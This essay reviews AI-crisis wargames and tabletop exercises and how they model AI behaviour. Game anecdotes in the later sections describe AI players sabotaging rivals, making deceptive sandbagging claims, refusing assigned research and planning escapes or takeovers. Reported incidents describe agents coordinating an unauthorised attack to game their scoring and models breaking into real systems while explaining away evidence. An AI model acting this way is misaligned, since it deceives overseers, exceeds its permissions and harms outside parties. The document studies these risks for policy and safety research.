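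In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has left 26 people dead in Los Angeles. The attack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president.

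The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting without human control carried out the attack. These agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players advise the president again and then review their first answers. In some sessions, the facilitator also asks what anyone could have done to prevent the crisis.

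Smith and colleagues, who ran the exercise four times in 2025, report that the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so attribution (finding out who was responsible) became the main concern. In every run, several players wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. The players also listed measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

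The discussion most relevant to deployment decisions was about shutting systems down, since withdrawing a system is also a deployment decision. In every run, players wanted to switch off machines that might be infected, but they doubted that the US government could do it once AI agents had spread. The government would have to know which machines were in use and reach the companies that built and operated them, some of which were abroad. Players also worried that a shutdown command might not work on a compromised machine, and some suggested building physical switches into the hardware.

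### Who played, and how notes became findings

The four groups were very different from one another.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
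| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and added policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. So even the officials were probably more interested in AI than a typical cabinet would be.

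The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion. RAND had done the same in 1995, and the practice suits an exercise designed to draw out ideas. But it means the runs can't be used to compare groups of participants. If the officials in the fourth run were more cautious than the analysts in the third, the reason could be their experience or the different options they were given.

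A notetaker listens for three things: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are judgements that the players' advice depends on, such as who launched the attack. Capabilities are things the players wish the government could do, and playbooks are plans they wish somebody had written in advance. The notetaker also records needs that the discussion implies but nobody states. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then review the notes from all the runs. For Robot Insurgency, they identified seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

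Some of these 19 items come from the same finding. The players' uncertainty about what to shut down, for example, produced four of them: two key issues (how to shut down specific systems, and which infrastructure to unplug), one capability (targeted shutdown) and one playbook (a plan for carrying it out). The categories are also biased towards requests for more preparation. A player who thinks existing plans would work has not named a capability or playbook, so a notetaker could easily leave that view out.

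Smith and colleagues usually report how many runs a topic came up in, which is helpful but doesn't measure the topic's importance. In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. In only one did players point out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so officials would need another way to communicate. If that is true, it undermines most of the other plans.

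### The later series

Since then RAND has run many more of these exercises, with other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Viral Uplift exercise, which had ten runs and 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and a pandemic follows. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The players' most urgent request was for better biological surveillance and early warning.

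They also debated whether to restrict AI models or to focus on the people likely to misuse them. The answer depends partly on another question they raised, whether AI only helps people who could already make such weapons or also enables others to make them. Restricting a model's release achieves little in the first case, but in the second it may be the only measure that works in time.

A disagreement of this kind is often more useful than a list of requests, because it shows which belief would have to change for the advice to change. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides the best example. It describes a different exercise, which was run six times. First, China announces a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American lab says it has already crossed the AGI threshold and asks the government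 for support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Labs that want government help with a launch, or hope to avoid government restrictions, would be wise to find out which of these beliefs the officials in charge hold. But the exercise can't show how common each belief is in Washington, because RAND chose the players.

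RAND has also combined notes from different scenarios. One synthesis, about crises in which people might lose control of AI, draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: an energy scenario in Europe, another in Korea, Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. A second synthesis, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, which used an economic crisis scenario and Business and Civil Society. A third, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios.

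The three reports may count some of the same games, so adding their numbers together would be a mistake. The two sets of 26 games share a scenario and overlap in time, and some of the 17 European games may also belong to the first set. An idea that appears in all three reports may therefore come from a single game.

The players in the economic games included business and civil-society leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia, as well as former officials. In nearly every game, they warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also feared that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND's researchers used an internal AI tool to synthesise the 26 sets of notes, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. Using a tool is understandable with that many notes, but summaries tend to lose minority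 views, and disagreements are among the most useful results of these exercises. A second team could code a sample of the notes by hand to check how much the tool missed.

### When the government loses its leverage

In 2026 the format reached serving governments outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet, so the groups had far more government experience than most of those in Robot Insurgency.

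The scenario is also closer to a deployment decision. A company has released FlowGPT, a frontier model that the players' government has publicly backed and funded, and criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet has to decide whether to act against the developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Any influence the government has over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, because criminals can switch models.

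The first turn exposed a problem with government support for labs. To act against the developer, the government had to admit that its oversight had failed and turn on a company it regarded as a strategic asset. Yet one of the officials' priorities was to use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. It is plausible that paying for a model gives a state both a right to ask questions about it and a reason to avoid learning about its problems.

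Officials also debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

In the second turn, the organisers gave the officials a strong case that restricting one model achieves little when an equivalent is freely available, so the officials only had to recognise it. It is also hard to measure how much the open-weight model changed their minds, because they had already spent a full round arguing about FlowGPT before it appeared. To separate the two effects, the organisers would need some groups to consider the open-weight model first.

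### A workshop in Ottawa

Canada held a looser exercise on 26 March 2025, a full-day workshop in Ottawa run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers of the workshop report can't tell whether a remark came from an intelligence official or someone at an AI company.

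Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers built their scenarios for 2030. They combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers (many, two or one), which gave 30 possible worlds. They chose five:

- AI progress stalls while adoption continues.
- AI stops just short of general human ability.
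- Several actors control superintelligent systems.
- A single actor controls one.
- Nobody controls it.

The organisers favoured extreme cases because these are harder and more neglected. They thought it highly unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but included that scenario because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

Participants had no roles and made no moves. They split into groups, and each group discussed a scenario whose outcome was already set. By Rubel's standard, this was a discussion, not a wargame. It could not show how anyone would choose between launching and delaying, but it did show what the participants assumed. The group whose scenario had several company-owned superintelligences worried that commercial incentives would favour rapid deployment over safety, and some members expected governments to nationalise the companies.

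Participants viewed a world with a single superintelligence very differently depending on who owned it. When an American company owned it, they argued about its benefits. Some thought it might solve every problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, not ideas. Several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would strike before the gap became too wide. When China owned it, participants identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They regarded the United States as an ally, but when asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some could suggest only hoping to stay on its good side.

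The report's overall finding is that governments must prepare for every kind of AI future, including superintelligence within five years. The workshop adds little support for this, since the organisers had chosen those futures and described them in a background paper beforehand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue more convincingly, without relying on the workshop, that even a five per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan.

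### Asking for what the scenario withholds

The same difficulty affects RAND's headline findings. In each of these exercises, the players' requests closely match whatever the scenario took away from them.

| Exercise | The problem in the scenario | A leading request |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody knows who launched the attack | Faster attribution |
| Viral Uplift | A virus made with AI causes a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |
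| Economic games | AI disrupts the economy | Real-time monitoring of the labour market |
| German, Dutch and French exercises | Only the developer can assess its model | Independent capacity to evaluate models |

Faster attribution is the clearest case. The organisers of Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity and listed how to respond to that uncertainty among the first turn's decisions, so it is unsurprising that players wanted to know who was responsible. Players asked for faster attribution again in seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits anger over AI and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that they struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. But that scenario also obscures who is responsible, so the second result is hardly independent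 confirmation of the first.

Still, the finding reflects more than the scenario's design. The scenario withheld the attacker's identity, which is realistic. Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that it is difficult to identify a real cyberattacker quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation. More importantly, the players worked out that different culprits called for incompatible responses. If they had concluded that the government should do the same thing in every case, the attacker's identity would have mattered much less.

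The value of attribution depends on the alternatives. Suppose players think there is a 30 per cent chance that China launched the attack. Confronting China is worth 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and cooperating is worth the reverse. Without attribution, the better choice is to cooperate, which is worth 0.7 on average. With attribution, the players always choose correctly and get 1, so the information is worth 0.3.

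Now suppose the measures that make sense whoever is to blame, such as isolating data centres, are worth 0.9 in either case. The players can take those measures without knowing who did it, so attribution adds only 0.1. These numbers are invented. The players identified both the conflicting responses and the all-purpose ones, but nobody measured how much worse the all-purpose ones would be.

Smith and colleagues plan to give players rapid attribution in some future runs. This would test whether attribution changes players' advice if other groups played the same scenario without it. The US Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes an earlier game designed around this question, a 2017 exercise on cyberattacks against private infrastructure. The organisers treated the attacker's identity, the targets and the effects of the attack as three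 variables that might shape the answer. For Robot Insurgency, one group could be told at the start that China is responsible, another that a rogue AI is, and a third nothing. If the third group gave much the same advice as the second, faster attribution would be less urgent than the players believed.

A budget would also help, because players in these exercises can ask for attribution, backup systems, secure communications and a dozen plans without giving anything up. If they could choose only three, the organisers would learn what they value most.

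The request for independent evaluation of AI models is harder to explain by the scenario alone. Players in Two Moonshots had to judge a lab's claim to have built AGI, and the European officials had only a developer's claims about its model, so both naturally wanted it. But the report on the economic games also recommends that governments test frontier systems themselves and stop relying on what labs report. A crisis about jobs and taxes doesn't obviously depend on whether a lab has tested its model honestly. Its appearance there too is modest evidence that the need is general, though RAND researchers wrote all three reports and may have been quick to notice that need.

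### Nobody plays the lab or the rival

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' decisions don't change events. If players in the first turn of Robot Insurgency recommend shutting down every robot in the country, the agents have still spread across the world a week later. The players therefore never find out whether their advice was good.

In the wargame Cyber Surprise, American intelligence discovers that a Chinese AI system is finding and repairing software flaws so fast that the United States is losing its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and the evidence points to China but doesn't prove it was responsible. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, which describes RAND's report on six sessions in 2025, many players wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access before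 it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model.

Real officials might feel the same pressure. But nobody in the room represented Beijing, so players could imagine retaliation for sabotage, such as a blackout in Chicago or a blockade of Taiwan, but never had to face it. Rubel's observation that players are more aggressive than they would be in life applies especially to a game that ends before the other side can respond.

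Labs are missing in the same way. The players in Two Moonshots often favoured investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and considered giving labs access to classified data. The government could have attached conditions, such as inspections or a delay before release. Someone studying deployment decisions would want to know whether a lab would accept those conditions, threaten to launch anyway or go to the press. Robot Insurgency's players suggested partnerships with AI labs to analyse a rogue model, since most AI talent is in the private sector. The exercise could not test whether labs would share what they knew while facing lawsuits from the families of the 26 people who died.

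A short exercise can include an opponent. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one in which members of two congressional committees played the American side. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The American players therefore faced moves they hadn't chosen, though the agent may not imitate Beijing well. For a deployment exercise, it would be simpler to invite two people from an AI lab and let them refuse the officials' requests.

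### Preparation instead of prediction

RAND's designers can fairly answer that much of this criticism misses their purpose. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, the exercise succeeds if it exposes the lack of a plan for shutting down infected machines and someone then writes one. It doesn't matter whether a real president would hear the same advice as the players give, or how China would respond to it.

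Smith and colleagues defend their mixed groups on similar grounds. They argue that AGI could affect almost every part of government, and nobody knows which part first, so people with different experience will notice different gaps. The exercise is short and needs no preparation for the same reason. When the first report came out in October 2025, the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds. A controlled experiment with a few dozen identical runs would have needed many of the same people for a single crisis.

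This is a good defence when the aim is to find gaps, because one official who knows that an agency has no backup communications is enough to establish the problem. But the defence depends on knowing who spoke, and Smith and colleagues attribute nearly everything to "participants". Readers can't tell whether a claim that the government can't shut down a network came from an official who may know or from a junior analyst who may be guessing. Breadth would be more useful if the reports marked which gaps came from people who had worked in the relevant agency, and if someone then checked with the agency.

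Preparation also requires some prediction. Governments have limited money and attention, so a plan for rogue robots competes with one for an AI-assisted pandemic. Choosing nine crises from all the possible ones implies a judgement about which are likely or dangerous enough to prepare for. The exercises don't test that judgement, because every session starts with the crisis under way.

Girven also calls the sessions a growing empirical base on how people reason about AGI, and says they are beginning to show how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. Measuring that change would require a standard for judging decisions, and groups that faced the same crisis at different speeds.

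*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses the notes more cautiously. This RAND study of how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks from AI combines observations from five tabletop exercises with a literature review and interviews with practitioners, so an idea from a two-hour session can be checked against what people in the field already know.

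## How games represent the AI systems

Nobody plays the AI agents in Robot Insurgency, so they can't bargain, hide or change their plans. In Intelligence Rising, labs build the AI, and a dice roll at the end determines whether it is safe. In other games, a person plays the AI, and a language model could play it too. With each approach, the designer settles some deployment questions in advance and leaves others to the players.

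| How the AI appears | Deployment questions that players can face | What the organisers settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A resource that labs build, with a safety check at the end | How much to invest in safety; whether to launch before a rival does | That the most advanced system is harmless until launch; the odds of passing the check |
| An event run by the organisers | Whether to restrict or withdraw a system that is already causing harm | That the system fails, how it fails, and that it doesn't react to the players |
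| A role played by a person | Whether to trust the system's test results and advice; whether to keep using it inside the lab; what to do if it resists withdrawal | What it may want, what it can do, and how many such systems exist |
| A role played by a language model | The same questions, in many more runs | The same things, plus the habits that the language model brings from its training |

The invented lab's model behaved well only when there were signs of a test. If the game treats the model as a resource, that warning can only change the odds of the safety check, and the lab has to decide whether to accept them. If the model's behaviour is a scripted event, the launch has usually happened already, and the players are dealing with the damage. If somebody plays the model, that player knows why it behaved that way and can decide whether to behave well in the next test too, so the lab's players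 have to work out how far to trust it.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests that a game that treats AI as a resource could have each new model earn money for its lab but carry some risk of being dangerous, with dangers ranging from hacking to an attempt to wipe out humanity. A lab would then face the launch decision several times in a game, usually with less than the whole world at stake. Its players could learn from a bad launch, which they can't do when a failed safety check ends the game.

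### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, runs a tabletop exercise in which a person plays the AI. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it surpasses humans at every task by the end of 2027. The scenario now sets the pace of progress in the exercise, so a game that unfolds much like *AI 2027* is not independent support for it.

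Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has described playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. One person played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Other runs have included players for China, Europe and the frontier labs. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training more powerful AI systems. Players chose actions that served their characters' goals, drawing on what they knew of AI or national security.

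Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The roll produced an AI that was not evil, but would preserve itself rather than do what was right for humanity if forced to choose. Other rolls can produce an AI with good goals, or a mix of good and bad ones. The organisers leave this to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

The AI player has a lot of freedom. In one run, the American AI refused to do more research on making AI more capable until the lab put people it trusted in charge, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. In another, the AI had good goals, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that the Western labs' systems were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below their ability. This horrified the other Western players.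 After the game, the AI player explained that the aim had been a smooth transition. In a third run, all the AIs had bad goals, but they refused to build stronger successors because they didn't expect to be able to control those successors.

These are only anecdotes that players and organisers have posted online, but they show possibilities that a safety check would never produce. They also bear on whether to use a model internally while delaying its release, a decision that many games skip. In Intelligence Rising, the researchers are human and do what the team tells them. A lab that relies on its own unreleased model for research has to consider whether the model is really trying, and a model that holds back for benevolent reasons may look the same as one that is planning something.

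Other organisations can run the exercise too. Sentient Futures ran it once unchanged to learn the mechanics, then rewrote it around animal welfare, as described in *AGIxAnimals Wargame*. The rewritten version took three hours and four rounds, while one player said the original took more than six hours. If outside groups kept the AI role but changed the facilitator, they could begin to tell which results depend on the *AI 2027* team's judgement.

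### What the roll of the dice decides

Drawing the AI's goals at random puts the human players in a realistic position, since they have to make decisions without knowing whether the system is safe. But someone has to choose the odds, and those odds can largely determine how many games end badly.

Suppose an AI with misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what people want) always defeats a group that launches quickly. Suppose also that an AI with good goals never attacks anyone, but 20 per cent of the games with such an AI end badly for some other reason, such as a war. If the chance of misaligned goals is *m*, the share of bad endings is *m* + 0.2(1 − *m*). Raising *m* from 10 to 90 per cent raises the share of bad endings from 28 to 92 per cent, even if the players make the same moves.

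The odds also affect how useful caution appears. Suppose delaying the launch gives groups time to find out what is wrong, so a misaligned AI defeats only 40 per cent of those that delay. Delay makes no difference when the AI has good goals.

| Chance of misaligned goals | Bad endings after a quick launch | Bad endings after a delay | Apparent benefit of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 22% | 6 points |
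| 50% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 90% | 92% | 38% | 54 points |

An organiser who thinks misalignment is unlikely would report that delay hardly matters, while one who thinks it nearly certain would report that delay saves the world in more than half of games, even though the players behaved identically in both cases. These numbers are invented, but the results of any game that draws the AI's goals by chance depend in this way on the odds the organiser sets.

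Organisers can avoid the problem by reporting the results separately for each kind of AI. In this example, they would report that misaligned AIs defeated all the quick launchers and 40 per cent of the groups that delayed. Readers could then apply their own estimate of *m*. Organisers would have to record and sort the AIs' goals consistently, which is harder when a single AI has a mixture of them. Pooling the existing runs is also risky because their starting assumptions differed. A player in one run thought its AI had started with an unrealistically optimistic set of goals, which combined following the lab's written rules with short-sighted cheating on tasks.

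### Two runs with opposite endings

One participant described playing two versions of the exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

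The participant attributes this to the United States' greater bargaining power. The United States has more computing power than China, so if talks fail it can carry on and will probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China will therefore accept almost any pause that leaves it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer a leading country that isn't worried. In the second game, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

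This argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on the facts about computing power, because two runs can't isolate the effect of changing which government was cautious. The AI's goals may also have differed between the runs. In the game that China led, the AI strongly sought power within some ethical limits. The American labs' tests missed this because they mostly looked for outrageous acts that the AI wouldn't have committed anyway. Tactics may also have mattered. One organiser thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for an early deal, although it had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

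Chance could produce the same pattern. If the AI's goals alone decided the ending, and good and bad goals were equally likely, two runs would end in opposite ways half the time, whatever the governments did. To test the participant's explanation, the organisers could give the AI player the same goals in both versions and have several groups play each version.

The second game also shows how a release decision can change the number of AIs that matter. For part of the game, a lab kept its best model to itself, and that one AI had nearly half of the world's computing power and was far ahead of the rest. At another stage, the public had access to the best models. One organiser said that the public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, but could have if there had been a pause. Copies of a model with different instructions also came into conflict. During a power struggle at an American lab, it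 mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's instructions.

A game with a single AI player who pursues a single set of goals leaves all of this out. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company. By early 2026 its creators thought that several companies were competing for the lead, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines two rivals only a month behind the leader. Designers who adopt that assumption probably need at least two AI players, because one person playing every AI knows all their plans and can coordinate them effortlessly.

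### Playing something more capable than any person

Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans. This is a serious objection to the approach, because no human can show what an AI that is supposed to outthink everyone would do, and the game may miss the moves that make it dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that players miss moves. A reader of *AI 2027*, with time to think, pointed out that a misaligned AI about to be caught would not just wait. It might prepare an escape, let a competitor steal it, or use what it knew about the staff to discredit those who distrusted it. A co-author of the scenario replied that none of this had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best the team had received so far.

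Organisers can respond by granting the AI abilities. The AI player states the AI's goal, and the facilitator rules that the AI is clever enough to achieve it, so nobody has to work out how. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes granting abilities in stages. The AI players would begin as spectators and, as labs produced better models, gain powers such as persuading people or taking control of computers and money. The AI's current abilities would probably be secret, and at the top level it would be almost unstoppable.

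This removes the limits of the human player, but it also gives the decision to whoever grants the abilities. The essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a game in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to shut it down around the world. By then, a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players lost because they largely agreed at the end that it would find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone, possibly one no human would think of.

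They may have been right. But the group's decision to withdraw AI worldwide failed because the players shared a belief about what a hidden superintelligence can do with very little hardware. A group that thought such an AI would be stuck for years would have recorded a win after the same moves. The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, according to the essay. That lesson is more useful to someone planning a withdrawal, because the players could have chosen differently.

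The timing of an AI's abilities also matters. In the game with the cautious Chinese government, AIs became so persuasive that they could effectively take over early on, and everybody important had an AI adviser. The participant who described the game wasn't sure that real AIs will be that persuasive. If organisers gave the AI the same skill two rounds later, a lab might have time to restrict the model before the lab's executives were taking the model's advice on whether to do so.

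Another response is to have several people play the AI. A team of three did so in The Endgame, but players were confused about whether the team represented a superintelligence or criminals using powerful models. The difference matters for deployment decisions because a lab can cut criminals off from a model far more easily than it can contain a superintelligence. In *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, Kokotajlo (2023) announced a game in which all the players together act as one misaligned AI and the game master controls the humans who oppose it. Someone has also suggested letting an online crowd play the AI in a successor to The Endgame.

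More players will think of more plans and can pursue several at once, which at least partly answers the complaint about imagination. A crowd could also check a plan for mistakes far faster than Adler could alone in half an hour. But a large group of people has trouble keeping a secret or agreeing on a plan, and copies of one model might not have these problems. The Treacherous Turn is also little use for studying how labs and governments decide, because a single game master makes all their choices.

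The third response is to read the result as a lower bound. If an ordinary person playing the AI can beat the other players, a superintelligence surely could too. This is a good argument about the AI's skill, but the bound holds only if everything else in the game is realistic or favours the humans. The AI player must not have abilities that a real system would lack, and the human side must be about as strong as it would be in life. In the exercise, however, one person represents the whole field of AI safety and has half an hour to deal with several months of events. On the other hand, the players may be more suspicious than busy lab staff would be, because people who come to play an *AI 2027* exercise already expect the AI to turn on them.

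Greater intelligence doesn't always make an AI more dangerous, either. The misaligned AIs that refused to build successors did so because they understood the risk to themselves. When the humans win, we learn almost nothing from the lower bound, because a more capable AI might have beaten them. A game in which a delayed launch saved the world is therefore weak evidence that a delay would be long enough. A win by an AI player would be a strong warning if the player used only abilities that current models have.

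### What real agents have done

Designers can now draw on real cases of serious misbehaviour by AI agents as well as their imagination. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them managed to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still took part.

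Adler's character put its own survival first. These agents had a much narrower aim, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. A player told to be selfish would have had no reason to do that. The agents also behaved differently from one another. Commenters in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out that one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and that another helped with the attack but vetoed a plan to deceive people.

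Anthropic's *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Each run involved a single model, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It did find recklessness, and biased reasoning in which models explained away signs that their surroundings were real.

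The models also responded differently to new information. Claude Mythos 5 carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

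A game could use these findings in the AI player's instructions. For example, the player's goal could be to get the current task marked as a success and to interpret doubtful evidence in whatever way allows the work to continue. Several people could play copies of the same model, and any of them could refuse to join the others. If the lab's players clearly forbid an action, some of the AI players would have to stop. This would give the lab a reason to write careful instructions, which make no difference when a single roll decides safety.

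The incidents also happened before any launch decision, while labs were testing their models, so a game that checks safety only at launch would leave them out. Designers could add a smaller safety roll for every turn in which a lab tests or uses a powerful model internally. Delaying a release would then still carry some risk, whereas in Intelligence Rising a team that holds its system back faces no further danger from it.

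Most games should probably give the lab's players worse information. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. When the company later tried out a monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic first described the incidents, in July, as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In a game, the facilitator could give the lab's players the model's own explanation and let them decide whether to believe it, instead of announcing that the model is misaligned.

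Designers can't take the odds for the dice from real incidents, however. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, but most of the transcripts gave a model no comparable opportunity. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in a replica, but Anthropic had designed the replica without any legitimate solution. Neither figure is the chance that a lab's next model will have bad goals. METR's investigation has gaps too. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and couldn't question the model mainly responsible. Commenters complained that the agreed scope also kept the investigators from asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, which is what someone setting the odds would most want to know.

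### A language model in the role

Designers could represent an AI system's conduct more realistically by having a language model play it. So far, organisers have tended to give language models other roles. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which an AI system played a hostile state in a fictional Arctic crisis, against defence attachés from NATO countries. The organisers wanted to know whether it could credibly simulate a state whose actions followed a single national strategy over time. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) presents a CIA project with the technology investor In-Q-Tel on people working with conversational AI. Testing how language models behave as national leaders does not establish how they would behave as themselves.

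A language model would have advantages as the AI player. Organisers could run hundreds of copies with different instructions, which would represent the swarm at OpenAI far better than three people at a table. The model could also keep up in a game where the AI acts much faster than the humans. It would also have tendencies that no designer had to invent, including whatever made the agents in the real incidents carry on when they should have stopped.

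A model asked to play a rogue AI may reproduce the stories about rogue AIs in its training data, and a model trained to be polite may play one too gently. The organisers' instructions could encourage either behaviour. Organisers could test for these effects by giving several models the same role and starting position, and by comparing how a model plays when told to be a misaligned AI with how it plays when only given a task and left to behave as it normally would.

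A deeper problem is that a model playing the AI in a wargame may recognise that it is in a game. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems. If a model attacks the other players in a wargame, it may be showing how it would treat real people, or it may be attacking because it has noticed that the situation isn't real.

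## Setting the scenario and its pace of AI progress

Human players also know that they are in a game, and designers usually respond by trying to make the scenario realistic. "Realistic" can mean that the events are likely, that players find them believable, or that players face the same pressures as the people who make the real decision. A scenario can do well on one of these and badly on another.

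Gruetzemacher and colleagues met one such conflict in Intelligence Rising, where players often resisted a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to gain lasting control. The facilitators accept that the players may have been right about markets, but they also suspect that people dismiss extreme outcomes because they seem alien, and point to the dominance of the East India Company in the 1700s. Dropping this future makes the game easier to believe but perhaps less accurate.

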